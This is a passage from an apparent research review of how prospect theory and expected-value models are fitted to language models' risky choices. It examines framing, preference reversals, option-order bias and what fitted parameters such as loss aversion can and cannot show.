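Prospect theory in its usual form doesn't predict this pattern either, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option it predicts. GPT-5.6's choices imply an exponent of 1 at the lowest stakes and, assuming no probability weighting, about 0.4 at the highest. A researcher who fitted either expected value or prospect theory to its choices over small sums would therefore predict that it gambles over large sums more often than it does. A utility function in which risk aversion rises with the stakes, such as Saha's,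 could in principle fit its choices over both small and large sums.

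## Patterns that rule models out without fitting parameters

Most of the comparisons so far depend on fitted parameters, so a different error rule or set of gambles could change the result. Some patterns of choice avoid this problem because a whole class of models cannot produce them with any parameter values. In the first study by Marks and Vollberg, the choices at ties rule out expected value with a logit rule but not the version with an added constant, while choices that change when only the wording changes can rule out both.

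### The same outcomes as gains and as losses

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions from psychology to 12 language models released between 2022 and 2024. One of them, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, describes the same outcomes in two ways:

| Starting gift | Sure option | Gamble | Final amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | win 500 | 50% chance of winning 1,000 | 1,500, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 |
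| 2,000 dollars | lose 500 | 50% chance of losing 1,000 | 1,500, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 |

Most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Expected value treats both versions as ties. Expected utility of total wealth must favour the same option in both, whichever it is, because the final amounts are the same. Adding a constant doesn't explain the switch, since it changes the probability of gambling equally in both versions. If that probability is p and the answers are independent, the human pattern appears with probability (1 − p) × p, which is at most 25%.

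GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the human pattern in all 100 of their runs, taking the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every run. For the first three language models, the switch rules out any theory of choice based only on final outcomes. It doesn't require all of prospect theory, because a power function mirrored for losses predicts the same switch without loss aversion or probability weighting.

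Two features of the test weaken the result. It put both versions in one prompt, so the answers were not independent, and it used the amounts from the 1979 paper, which the models had probably seen in training.

Two more of the questions concern other parts of prospect theory. The table shows the share of answers that matched the typical human response.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
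|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses with the same final amounts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probability weighting question is a choice between a 0.1% chance of 5,000 and a sure 5, first as gains and then as losses. People tend to take the long shot when it is a gain and the sure option when it is a loss. None of the four models ever gave that pair of answers. This is evidence against human-like probability weights, and it accompanies the strongest evidence here for a reference point.

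Bini and colleagues conclude that newer or larger language models answer questions about preferences more like humans do. The four newest large models were 27 percentage points more likely to give human-like answers than their predecessors, and 22 points more likely than smaller models of the same generation, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. These estimates rest on only six questions, three of which concern other matters, such as impatience. The trend may also not have continued, since OpenAI's later models moved closer to expected value in the experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues.

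The answers also depended on the rest of the prompt. Bini and colleagues asked the models to act as rational investors, and in one condition added a summary of prospect theory with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes. On the three questions in the table, adding the summary lowered the share of rational answers across the 12 models by 29 points. As with the abstracts in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, text about human biases seems to have moved the models' choices towards those biases.

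### One set of numbers in seven stories

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, using new scenarios that the models could not have memorised. Every scenario offered a choice between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. The gain version presented the points as an improvement. The loss version presented them as preventing a decline in the business, career and championship scenarios, and as securing control of threatened territory or trade routes in the other four. Each model answered each version 25 times.

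| Scenario | Took the sure option, gain version | Took the sure option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

In the first four rows, the models took more risk when the story was about losses, as prospect theory predicts. The career scenario shows a strong effect in the opposite direction. Of the 35 combinations of language model and scenario, 14 showed significantly more risk-taking in the loss version, 8 showed significantly less, and 13 showed no significant difference.

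Expected value with a logit rule predicts that each option is equally likely to be chosen in every cell of this table, so it fails. Adding a fixed preference for the sure option doesn't fix this, because that preference would have to change with the wording.

Prospect theory with one set of parameters also has trouble explaining these results. Because the amounts and probabilities are the same in every row, it has to predict a single figure for the whole gain column, but the actual figures run from 40% to 89%. Pooling the five language models didn't create this spread, since all five took more risk in the loss version of the championship game and less in the loss version of the career scenario. A researcher could fit separate parameters to each story, but those parameters would predict nothing about an eighth story. Any rival model that uses only the stated amounts and probabilities has the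 same problem.

The models' choices between the risky options don't fit the usual human parameters either. With Tversky and Kahneman's medians, the sure 0.5 is worth 0.543 on the value function's scale, the 25% chance of 2 is worth 0.535, and the 50% chance of 1 is worth only 0.421. Yet in the gain version of the career scenario, the language models chose the 50% chance 52% of the time and the 25% chance about 5% of the time.

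A defender of prospect theory could reply that more than points was at stake. In some of its explanations, o3 calculated that all three expected values were 0.5 and then decided on other grounds, such as casualties or the need to deter an opponent. If the stories attach different consequences to the same number of points, a chooser with stable preferences may well choose differently from one story to the next. That defence is reasonable, but it also means the table can't test any model of choice based on points.

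It also weakens the most striking row. The game is tied in the gain version, so a sure lead of half a point is nearly a sure win. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, and none of the options as stated would close the gap. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in the first case and take risks in the second, whatever their attitude to gains and losses. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice. The two versions therefore describe different situations, unlike the two versions of the 1979 question.

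In the mathematical version described earlier, Payne put the starting position either below or at the reference point. GPT-4o and o3 showed no difference between gains and losses there, which he takes as a sign that the difference comes from language. But he also specified a linear value function and asked for the action with the highest expected value. Any model that follows instructions would show no difference on such a problem, so we can learn little from this part of the experiment about what the stories add.

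### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but set a higher price on the unlikely one. The participants in Bordalo and colleagues' pricing experiment did the same on average. If the reference point stays fixed, expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory can produce this reversal only through noise, whatever their parameters.

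A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for such reversals. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. In response to separate prompts, the models chose between the two gambles and gave a selling price for each. Each model answered ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest.

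If c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble and v is the probability that its price is higher, the rate of inconsistency is:

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

The first term is the classic reversal and the second is its opposite. The table shows the averages for the main prompt format.

| Reasoning setting | Total inconsistency | Chose the safer, priced the riskier higher | Chose the riskier, priced the safer higher |
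|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 25.4% | 5.3% |

Inconsistency fell for all four language models at the highest setting, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. In eight other pairs, one gamble was plainly better than the other. Inconsistency was low on these pairs, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to trade off probability against payoff.

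Random answers alone would not give this result. A language model that tossed a coin for every choice and every price comparison would be inconsistent 50% of the time, but equally often in each direction. In the experiment, the classic direction was more than four times as common as its opposite.

Equal prices are harder to dismiss, because the experiment counted half of them as a higher price for the riskier gamble. Suppose a language model prices two gambles at the same expected value and always breaks the tie by choosing the safer one. It would be counted as inconsistent 50% of the time, always in the classic direction, even though it never priced the riskier gamble higher. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected values, so this could account for part of the averages. The strongest evidence against fixed values would come from pairs in which a language model usually chose the safer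 gamble but usually priced the riskier one clearly higher.

Regret theory can accommodate such a reversal, because a price compares a gamble with a sure amount while a choice compares it with the other gamble. Take a 75% chance of 4 dollars and a 40% chance of 7.50, which both have an expected value of 3. Suppose that one draw decides both gambles, and the safer one wins whenever the riskier one does. With an α of 2, only the squared differences matter, because the plain differences cancel out:

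- Against a sure 3, the safer gamble scores 0.75 × 1² − 0.25 × 3² = −1.5, so its price is below 3.
- Against a sure 3, the riskier gamble scores 0.40 × 4.5² − 0.60 × 3² = 2.7, so its price is above 3.
- Against the riskier gamble, the safer one scores 0.35 × 4² − 0.40 × 3.5² = 0.7, so the chooser takes the safer one.

This is the classic reversal, and it occurs for any positive κ, but only when the gambles share a draw. If separate draws decide the gambles, the last score becomes −2.1 and the chooser takes the riskier gamble, in line with the prices.

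Salience theory also allows reversals, because the payoffs that stand out when someone prices a gamble alone may not stand out when they compare it with another gamble. The priority heuristic predicts a choice of the safer gamble in this example, because the chances of winning nothing differ by 35 percentage points, but it has no rule for setting prices.

Prospect theory can also explain the result if the reference point moves. Someone who names a selling price may think of the gamble as already theirs, so that selling it means giving up a possible prize. Psychologists have also proposed that a question about price may draw attention to amounts of money, while a question about choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. This explanation involves neither a comparison nor a reference point. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that the language models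 recognised a famous experiment and repeated its result.

### A map of preferences over three outcomes

A pattern across many gambles can also exclude expected utility whatever the curve of its utility function. If every gamble pays 0, 50 or 100 dollars, and nothing has a utility of 0, the value of a gamble is:

V = p₅₀ × u(50) + p₁₀₀ × u(100)

Suppose that 50 dollars has 60% of the utility of 100 dollars, and 0 dollars has none. Under expected utility theory, raising the chance of winning 50 dollars by ten percentage points is then always as good as raising the chance of winning 100 by six, whatever the starting probabilities. On a triangular map of all gambles over these three payoffs, the lines that join equally good gambles are therefore straight and parallel. A different utility function can change only their slope. Prospect theory's lines are generally curved because the weight of each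 payoff depends on the probabilities of the other payoffs.

Zhu and colleagues drew this map for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked it to choose between two random gambles, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a new random gamble and repeated this 3,000 times. The prompts never mentioned earlier choices. Gambles the model chooses more often survive longer, so the sequence spends the most time around the gambles it prefers. If its choices follow a logit rule, the logarithm of the density on the map rises in proportion to V.

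Neither expected utility nor prospect theory matched the resulting map. This counts more against expected utility, because every version of it predicts straight, parallel lines. Zhu and colleagues plotted only one version of prospect theory, with human parameters (an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.52), and did not refit it to Gemma's choices.

The researchers also made the comparison by eye. They smoothed the map but did not report how much its lines could have bent by chance alone. A firmer test would fit both theories to the 3,000 choices and measure how well each predicts choices between new gambles.

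Zhu and colleagues made a second map from the same gambles by asking Gemma how much of a starting 100 dollars it would pay to play each one. This map was coarser than the first and looked quite different. If a single value for each gamble determined both choices and prices, the two maps should rank the gambles in the same order. Some of the difference could come from a habit of naming round amounts, but the result is consistent with the reversals in the newer language models.

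### The order of the options

If a language model changes its answer when the options are reordered, no model based only on payoffs and probabilities can predict all of its choices.

Buchanan and Foster measured the limit for seven open language models, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-4-31B. They presented every pair of investments in both orders and counted how often each one picked the same position both times, and so switched investments.

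| Type of pair | Same position picked in both orders | Best possible accuracy without a position term |
|---|---|---|
| One investment plainly better | 0% | 100% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 93% |
| Nearly equal value | 42% | 79% |

The best accuracy in the last column is 100% minus half the figure in the middle column, because a prediction that ignores order is right once and wrong once whenever a language model picks the same position twice.

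The order of the options matters most when they are close in value, as they are in many of the pairs that separate rival theories. The same happens outside choices about money. *Consider, Then Choose* reports that reordering questions' 20 possible answers changed 7% of the language model's answers when it was almost certain and more than a third when its top probability was below 0.8. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much language models would pay for features such as a view. Smaller models often had a strong order bias or made choices that a logit model of value explained poorly.

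Researchers can add a position term, s, to the logit rule:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s − β × [V(first) − V(second)]))

A positive s favours the first option. Buchanan and Foster estimated an s of 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B. At that value, the model would choose the first of two equally valued options 67% of the time. Over 400 such choices, including the term would lower the misfit by about 24 and improve BIC by about 42 points after the penalty for the extra parameter. That improvement is four times the gap between expected value and prospect theory in the earlier 400-choice example.

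Every rival model, including expected value, needs the same term for a preference for the first option. If the gamble comes first in half of the prompts, omitting the term makes all the models less accurate, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the gamble always comes first, a preference for the first option can't be distinguished from a preference for gambling. In choices between a mixed gamble and nothing, that preference could then lower the fitted λ in prospect theory.

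A single value of s may not hold across different sets of investments. For Qwen3-8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated an s of 0.30 with one set and −0.97 with another drawn from the same range. A term fitted to the first set would worsen predictions for the second. Researchers should therefore estimate s from the fitting data and score it on held-out pairs in both orders.

Alternatively, researchers can cancel the position effect separately for each pair of options. Suppose the log-odds of picking the first option are 1.2 when the gamble comes first and 0.2 when the sure option comes first. Half the difference, 0.5, is the preference for the gamble, and half the sum, 0.7, is the effect of position. Buchanan and Foster used this method for the open models, whose log-odds they could read directly. For other systems, researchers have to estimate the log-odds from repeated answers.

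Simply averaging the choice frequencies over both orders works less well when position has a strong effect. With the same preference of 0.5 and a position effect of 3, a language model takes the gamble 97% of the time when it comes first and 8% when it comes second. The average of 52% looks like indifference, but without the position effect the model would take the gamble 62% of the time. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order, which kept position from favouring any particular gamble but could have pulled the frequencies in their map towards 50% in this way. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, position decided 27% of Gemma-2-9B's choices between investments of nearly equal value.

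Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove the problem in small models. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the position term grew from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Order hardly affected the choices of the models trained for reasoning in Ge and colleagues' study, so the limit matters much less for them.

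## What fitted parameters mean when a simpler model predicts as well

Suppose researchers report that a language model has a λ of 1.5. They may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that the number summarises the choices they collected, that it predicts choices the language model has yet to make, or that the language model actually gives losses more weight than gains when it chooses.

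### Summary, prediction and cause

A fitted parameter summarises past choices only if its model fits them closely and no very different value fits about as well. GPT-5.1's estimates in the study by Ge and colleagues fail the second condition, because two sets of parameter values with opposite meanings fitted almost equally well. A model doesn't have to fit better than expected value to summarise the choices, but if expected value with noise fits equally well, it summarises them with fewer parameters.

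Prediction is a stricter test, in which the model with λ has to predict choices between new gambles better than expected value with noise does. If the researchers want to apply λ outside their experiment, it should also predict choices under other wordings, because users will word their prompts differently.

Even accurate predictions don't reveal what produces the choices, whether a person or a language model makes them. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers often assume people choose only as if they did prospect theory's calculations. It proposes that parameters such as loss aversion (λ) describe how people divide their attention, and reports two experiments that test this. An equivalent test for a language model would be to find an internal signal that responds to losses, change its strength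 and check whether λ changes as expected.

### Prospect theory against a coin toss

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether prospect theory describes language models well enough for its parameters to mean anything. They took 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier study of people in Vietnam and had seven language models from 2024 and 2025 choose 256 times from each pair. They counted a fit as reliable if the predicted choice frequencies were off by no more than 0.20 on average and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10.

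| Language model | Exponent | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | yes |
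| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | yes |

The five reliable fits are little evidence that prospect theory predicts better than simpler models, because they were compared only with random guessing. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for comparisons with other models. They also used prompts that discouraged choosing by expected value. They told the open models not to reason, and they let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but not calculate expected values.

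The two failures are also hard to interpret because the formula that turns values into choice probabilities has no inverse temperature, β, so the exponent has to account for noise as well as caution. In the first pair, the safer option pays 40 with probability 0.30 and otherwise 10, for an expected value of 19. The riskier option pays 68 with probability 0.10 and otherwise 5, for an expected value of 11.3. If a language model took the safer option 78% of the time, an expected-value model with a β of about 0.16 would predict that rate. Without β, the expected-value model predicts 99.95%. Lowering the exponent to 0.5 brings that prediction down to 78% without β, because it shrinks the gap between the two options' values.

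A noisy chooser with no aversion to risk could therefore look risk-averse. All seven exponents are between 0.43 and 0.60. The researchers mostly interpret this as a consistent degree of risk aversion, but leaving out the parameter could have produced some of the similarity. It could also have caused the failures, because a low exponent makes the formula predict noisy choices, so it would fit a cautious and consistent language model badly.

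The noise ceiling also limits pseudo-R². If a language model takes one option 70% of the time, even a perfect prediction of that rate has a pseudo-R² of only 0.12. That explains how Qwen2.5-7B can have the smallest average error in the table and a pseudo-R² of only 0.116.

The estimates of loss aversion (λ) are the least reliable. Only seven of the 35 pairs included losses, and three of the λ estimates seem to be at the limits of the permitted range, 0.01 and 4. Qwen2.5-7B's fit met both criteria for reliability, yet its λ was 0.01, which would mean that losses have almost no effect on its choices.

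Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced percentages with phrases such as "highly likely", matched to each open model's own interpretation. In the first round they changed only pairs without losses, yet Mistral-7B's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. λ may have shifted to compensate for changes in the other parameters, or the answers may have changed because the prompts included earlier decisions. When the researchers reworded only the riskier options, Mistral-7B's λ rose to 2.26.

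The matching of phrases to probabilities was rough (for Qwen2.5-7B, "somewhat likely" stood for 10%), so some of these shifts may reflect different perceived odds. Even so, a λ that shifts this much cannot predict choices under a new wording.

### A λ above 1 without loss aversion

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated five prospect theory parameters for Qwen2.5-32B from its choices between gambles and sure amounts. They did not fit a rival model. For gains, the exponent was 1.06 and the weighting parameter was 1.00, values at which prospect theory nearly reduces to expected value. For losses, the exponent was 0.93 and the weighting parameter was 0.80. The loss aversion parameter, λ, was 1.54.

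The researchers take this λ to mean that a gain has to be about 1.5 times as large as a loss to make up for it. That would be true if gains and losses had the same exponent, but the fitted exponents are 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses. At the smallest amount in the study, 20, a loss counts only about 1.04 times as much as an equal gain, and at the largest, 200, it counts about 0.77 times as much. So at larger stakes the fitted value function gives gains more weight than losses, even though λ is well above 1.

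Corazzini and colleagues also told the language model to play as Joseph or as Kelly. λ was 0.80 for both names, so they conclude that gender made no difference in this task. But giving the player a name apparently cut λ by almost half. With the new exponents, a loss of 200 would count only about 6% as much as an equal gain, which is hard to believe. The fit for gambles involving losses was also modest, with an R² of 0.61. They nevertheless conclude that language models exhibit loss aversion.

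### Habits that look like preferences

A habit of declining ties can also produce a λ above 1, as it did in the stock trades of Marks and Vollberg. How far above 1 depends on the spacing of the losses in the list of gambles. Suppose a language model follows expected value but declines every tie, and a researcher offers it coin tosses with a possible gain of 10 dollars. The model declines the toss with a possible loss of 10 dollars, which is a tie, and accepts the one with the next smaller loss. If the losses go down in steps of 1 dollar, λ is between 10/10 and 10/9, with a midpoint of 1.06. If they go down in steps of 5 dollars, λ is between 10/10 and 10/5, with a midpoint of 1.50. The same habit would look like mild loss aversion with the first list and fairly strong loss aversion with the second.

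Similarly, an exponent below 1 can stand in for a general preference for sure options. Imagine a language model that follows expected value but gambles only if the gamble is worth at least 5 dollars more than the sure option. Offered a 50% chance of 100 dollars, it switches to the sure option at 45 dollars, as a chooser with an exponent of 0.87 would. That is almost the median exponent that Tversky and Kahneman found for people. Other choices distinguish the two explanations:

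| Choice | Sure options worth an extra 5 dollars | Exponent of 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 or a sure amount | switches at 45 | switches at about 45 |
| 50% chance of 1,000 or a sure amount | switches at 495 | switches at about 450 |
| 50% chance of losing 100 or a sure loss of 50 | sure loss | gamble |
| 50% chance of 100 or 25% chance of 210 | 25% chance of 210 | 50% chance of 100 |

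A study that offered only the first kind of choice, always with stakes near 100 dollars, could report an exponent of 0.87 as risk aversion. But its predictions would fail for larger stakes, losses and choices without a sure option.

### Reading preferences from the scores

The best case for treating a language model's fitted parameters as preferences comes from Buchanan and Foster, who tested 12 language models in June 2026. They start from the scores, u, that a language model gives to the possible one-letter answers before the software converts them into probabilities. For the answers A and B, with a sampling temperature of τ, the odds are:

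P(A) / P(B) = exp([u(A) − u(B)] / τ)

This is the logit rule, with scores as values and 1/τ as the inverse temperature. It gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random amount from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the highest total. The economist Daniel McFadden used this kind of noise to model human choices in the 1970s. The noise is an assumption in models of people, but for a language model's one-letter answer it follows from how the software samples text. This doesn't hold for answers that follow a chain of reasoning, because the reasoning varies from run to run and changes the scores.

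The logit rule holds whatever the scores depend on, so it is not evidence of a preference. It would hold just as exactly if a language model gave A a high score only because A came first. The scores suggest a preference only if one formula can predict them across many different choices. Buchanan and Foster tried this formula for an investment with an expected return of m percent and a standard deviation of s:

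V = m − k × (m² + s²)

The parameter k measures risk aversion, and when k is 0, the formula gives the expected value. Estimates of k were positive for all 12 language models and ranged from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral-3-8B. For an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30, the formula subtracts about 3 points with the lowest estimate of k and 11 with the highest.

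The choices were also largely coherent. The language models always favoured a plainly better investment. Their preferences among three investments formed a consistent ranking in at least 95% of cases for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 86%. But when both options were the same investment, Gemma-4-31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always picked the same letter.

For the seven open models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the gap between the scores for A and B. Buchanan and Foster had chosen these pairs of gambles to vary widely in risk and return, which makes a high figure easier to reach. With randomly drawn pairs, the formula explained 48% to 71%. The researchers read the scores directly, so the remaining variation can't be sampling noise, and the formula must leave out something that affects the scores.

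The estimates of k also depended on how the prompt presented the same investments:

| Language model | Main prompt | Compact layout | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

Gemma-4-31B's estimate is steady enough to be useful for prediction. Llama-3.1-8B's estimate is too unsteady for that, because the compact layout changed the model from one of the more cautious to nearly indifferent to risk.

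### Fine-tuning as a check

Buchanan and Foster checked their method by giving a language model a known preference. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B towards a k of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, adjusting each until the gap between its scores for A and B matched the formula. They also trained both copies to ignore the order of the options. On investments not in the training data, they estimated k at 0.000087 for the first copy and 0.004560 for the second.

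Buchanan and Foster say that both targets fall within the 95% intervals, but the targets are about four of their reported standard errors from the estimates. The estimates differ from the targets by 13% and 1%, which is small in practical terms. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in both trained copies, compared with 89% for the original model.

The experiment with the trained copies shows that the method can recover a preference when the language model has one of the assumed form. The formula fits the untrained models less well than it fits these copies, especially on random pairs. The trained copies meet the requirements for both summary and prediction, at least under the prompt used in training. The experiment also shows what caused their choices to follow the formula, but it can't show that the original model's choices come from the same kind of calculation.

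### Expected utility or some other index

The formula for V is a form of expected utility in which a return of x has a utility of x − kx². But the results support expected utility in particular only weakly, because any model that gives each option a fixed value, including prospect theory with a fixed reference point, predicts consistent rankings.

The choices also can't reveal loss aversion or probability weighting, because the prompts gave no separate payoffs or probabilities. Buchanan and Foster did not fit a rival formula, such as one that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, or test for Allais-type reversals, which would count against expected utility.

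Taken literally, the formula also implies that with Ministral-3-8B's k, utility falls once the return exceeds about 44%, so the language model should prefer a guaranteed return of 44% to one of 60%. The formula is better understood as an approximation over the range of investments in the study. Expected utility also failed to match the map that Zhu and colleagues drew for Gemma-2-9B, one of the 12 language models.

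### The same dispute about people

Researchers also disagree about what the parameters mean for people. Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu (2024) asked in their paper's title whether prospect theory is really a theory of choice. Much of the evidence for the fourfold pattern comes from experiments in which people value one gamble at a time, and the pattern is weaker when people choose directly between gambles. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. The averages agreed with prospect theory's usual account, but the estimates varied systematically with the procedure. A language model's parameters may therefore differ from a published human benchmark only because the tasks differed.

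Oprea (2024) went further by removing the risk. He asked people to value sets of boxes containing money. In one version they would receive the contents of a box chosen at random, which could give them a 10% chance of $25. In the other they would receive the equivalent share for certain, such as 10% of $25. The fourfold pattern and loss aversion appeared in both versions, which suggests that they came from difficulty with the calculation rather than attitudes to risk. In Shubatt and Yang's (2024) theory, options are harder to compare when they involve sharper tradeoffs, and this difficulty can produce apparent probability weighting and preference reversals.

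Oprea's result is disputed. According to a re-analysis, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, it came from the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Those participants chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in previous studies.

The same experiment would be easy to run on a language model. If the model overvalued both a 10% chance of 25 dollars and a guaranteed payment of 10% of 25 dollars, its fitted γ would probably reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference for long shots.

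*Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* (2025) reports that a different model fits even the data behind the 1992 theory better than prospect theory does. The model assumes that a random mixture of two gambles always ranks between them in preference. The paper concludes that the 1992 data contain no evidence of probability weighting.

Whether decision weights depend on rank is also disputed. In an experiment by the economists Bernheim and Sprenger, changing a payoff's rank changed its estimated weight by at most about 3%, whereas prospect theory parameters fitted to the same people implied changes of 20% to 40%. Wakker (2024) argues that their line of research contains serious mistakes. If the result holds, the parameters summarised one set of choices but failed to predict another.

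### What to report beside the parameters

Readers need four results to judge what a fitted parameter means:

- The fit of expected value with noise, using the same error rule as prospect theory. If prospect theory's version has a term for option order or a general reluctance to gamble, expected value should have it too.
- Scores for both models on gambles left out of the fit, with every repeat and rewording of a gamble kept on the same side of the split.
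- The share of ties in which the language model took the sure option, separately for gains, losses and mixed gambles.
- The share of choices that changed when the researchers reversed the options.

An invented example shows how these results can change how we interpret a parameter. A language model decides whether to accept gambles that mix gains and losses, and one in five of these gambles is a tie. The fitted λ is 1.2. The model declines 85% of the ties, and reversing the order of the options hardly affects its choices. The table gives the log loss on held-out gambles, where lower is better.

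| Held-out choices | Expected value with noise | Prospect theory without probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Ties | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.20 |

λ improves the predictions only at ties, so it would be more accurate to report that the language model follows expected value with some noise and usually declines a gamble whose expected value is exactly zero. A reader who saw only λ and the first row would probably conclude instead that the language model is mildly loss averse.
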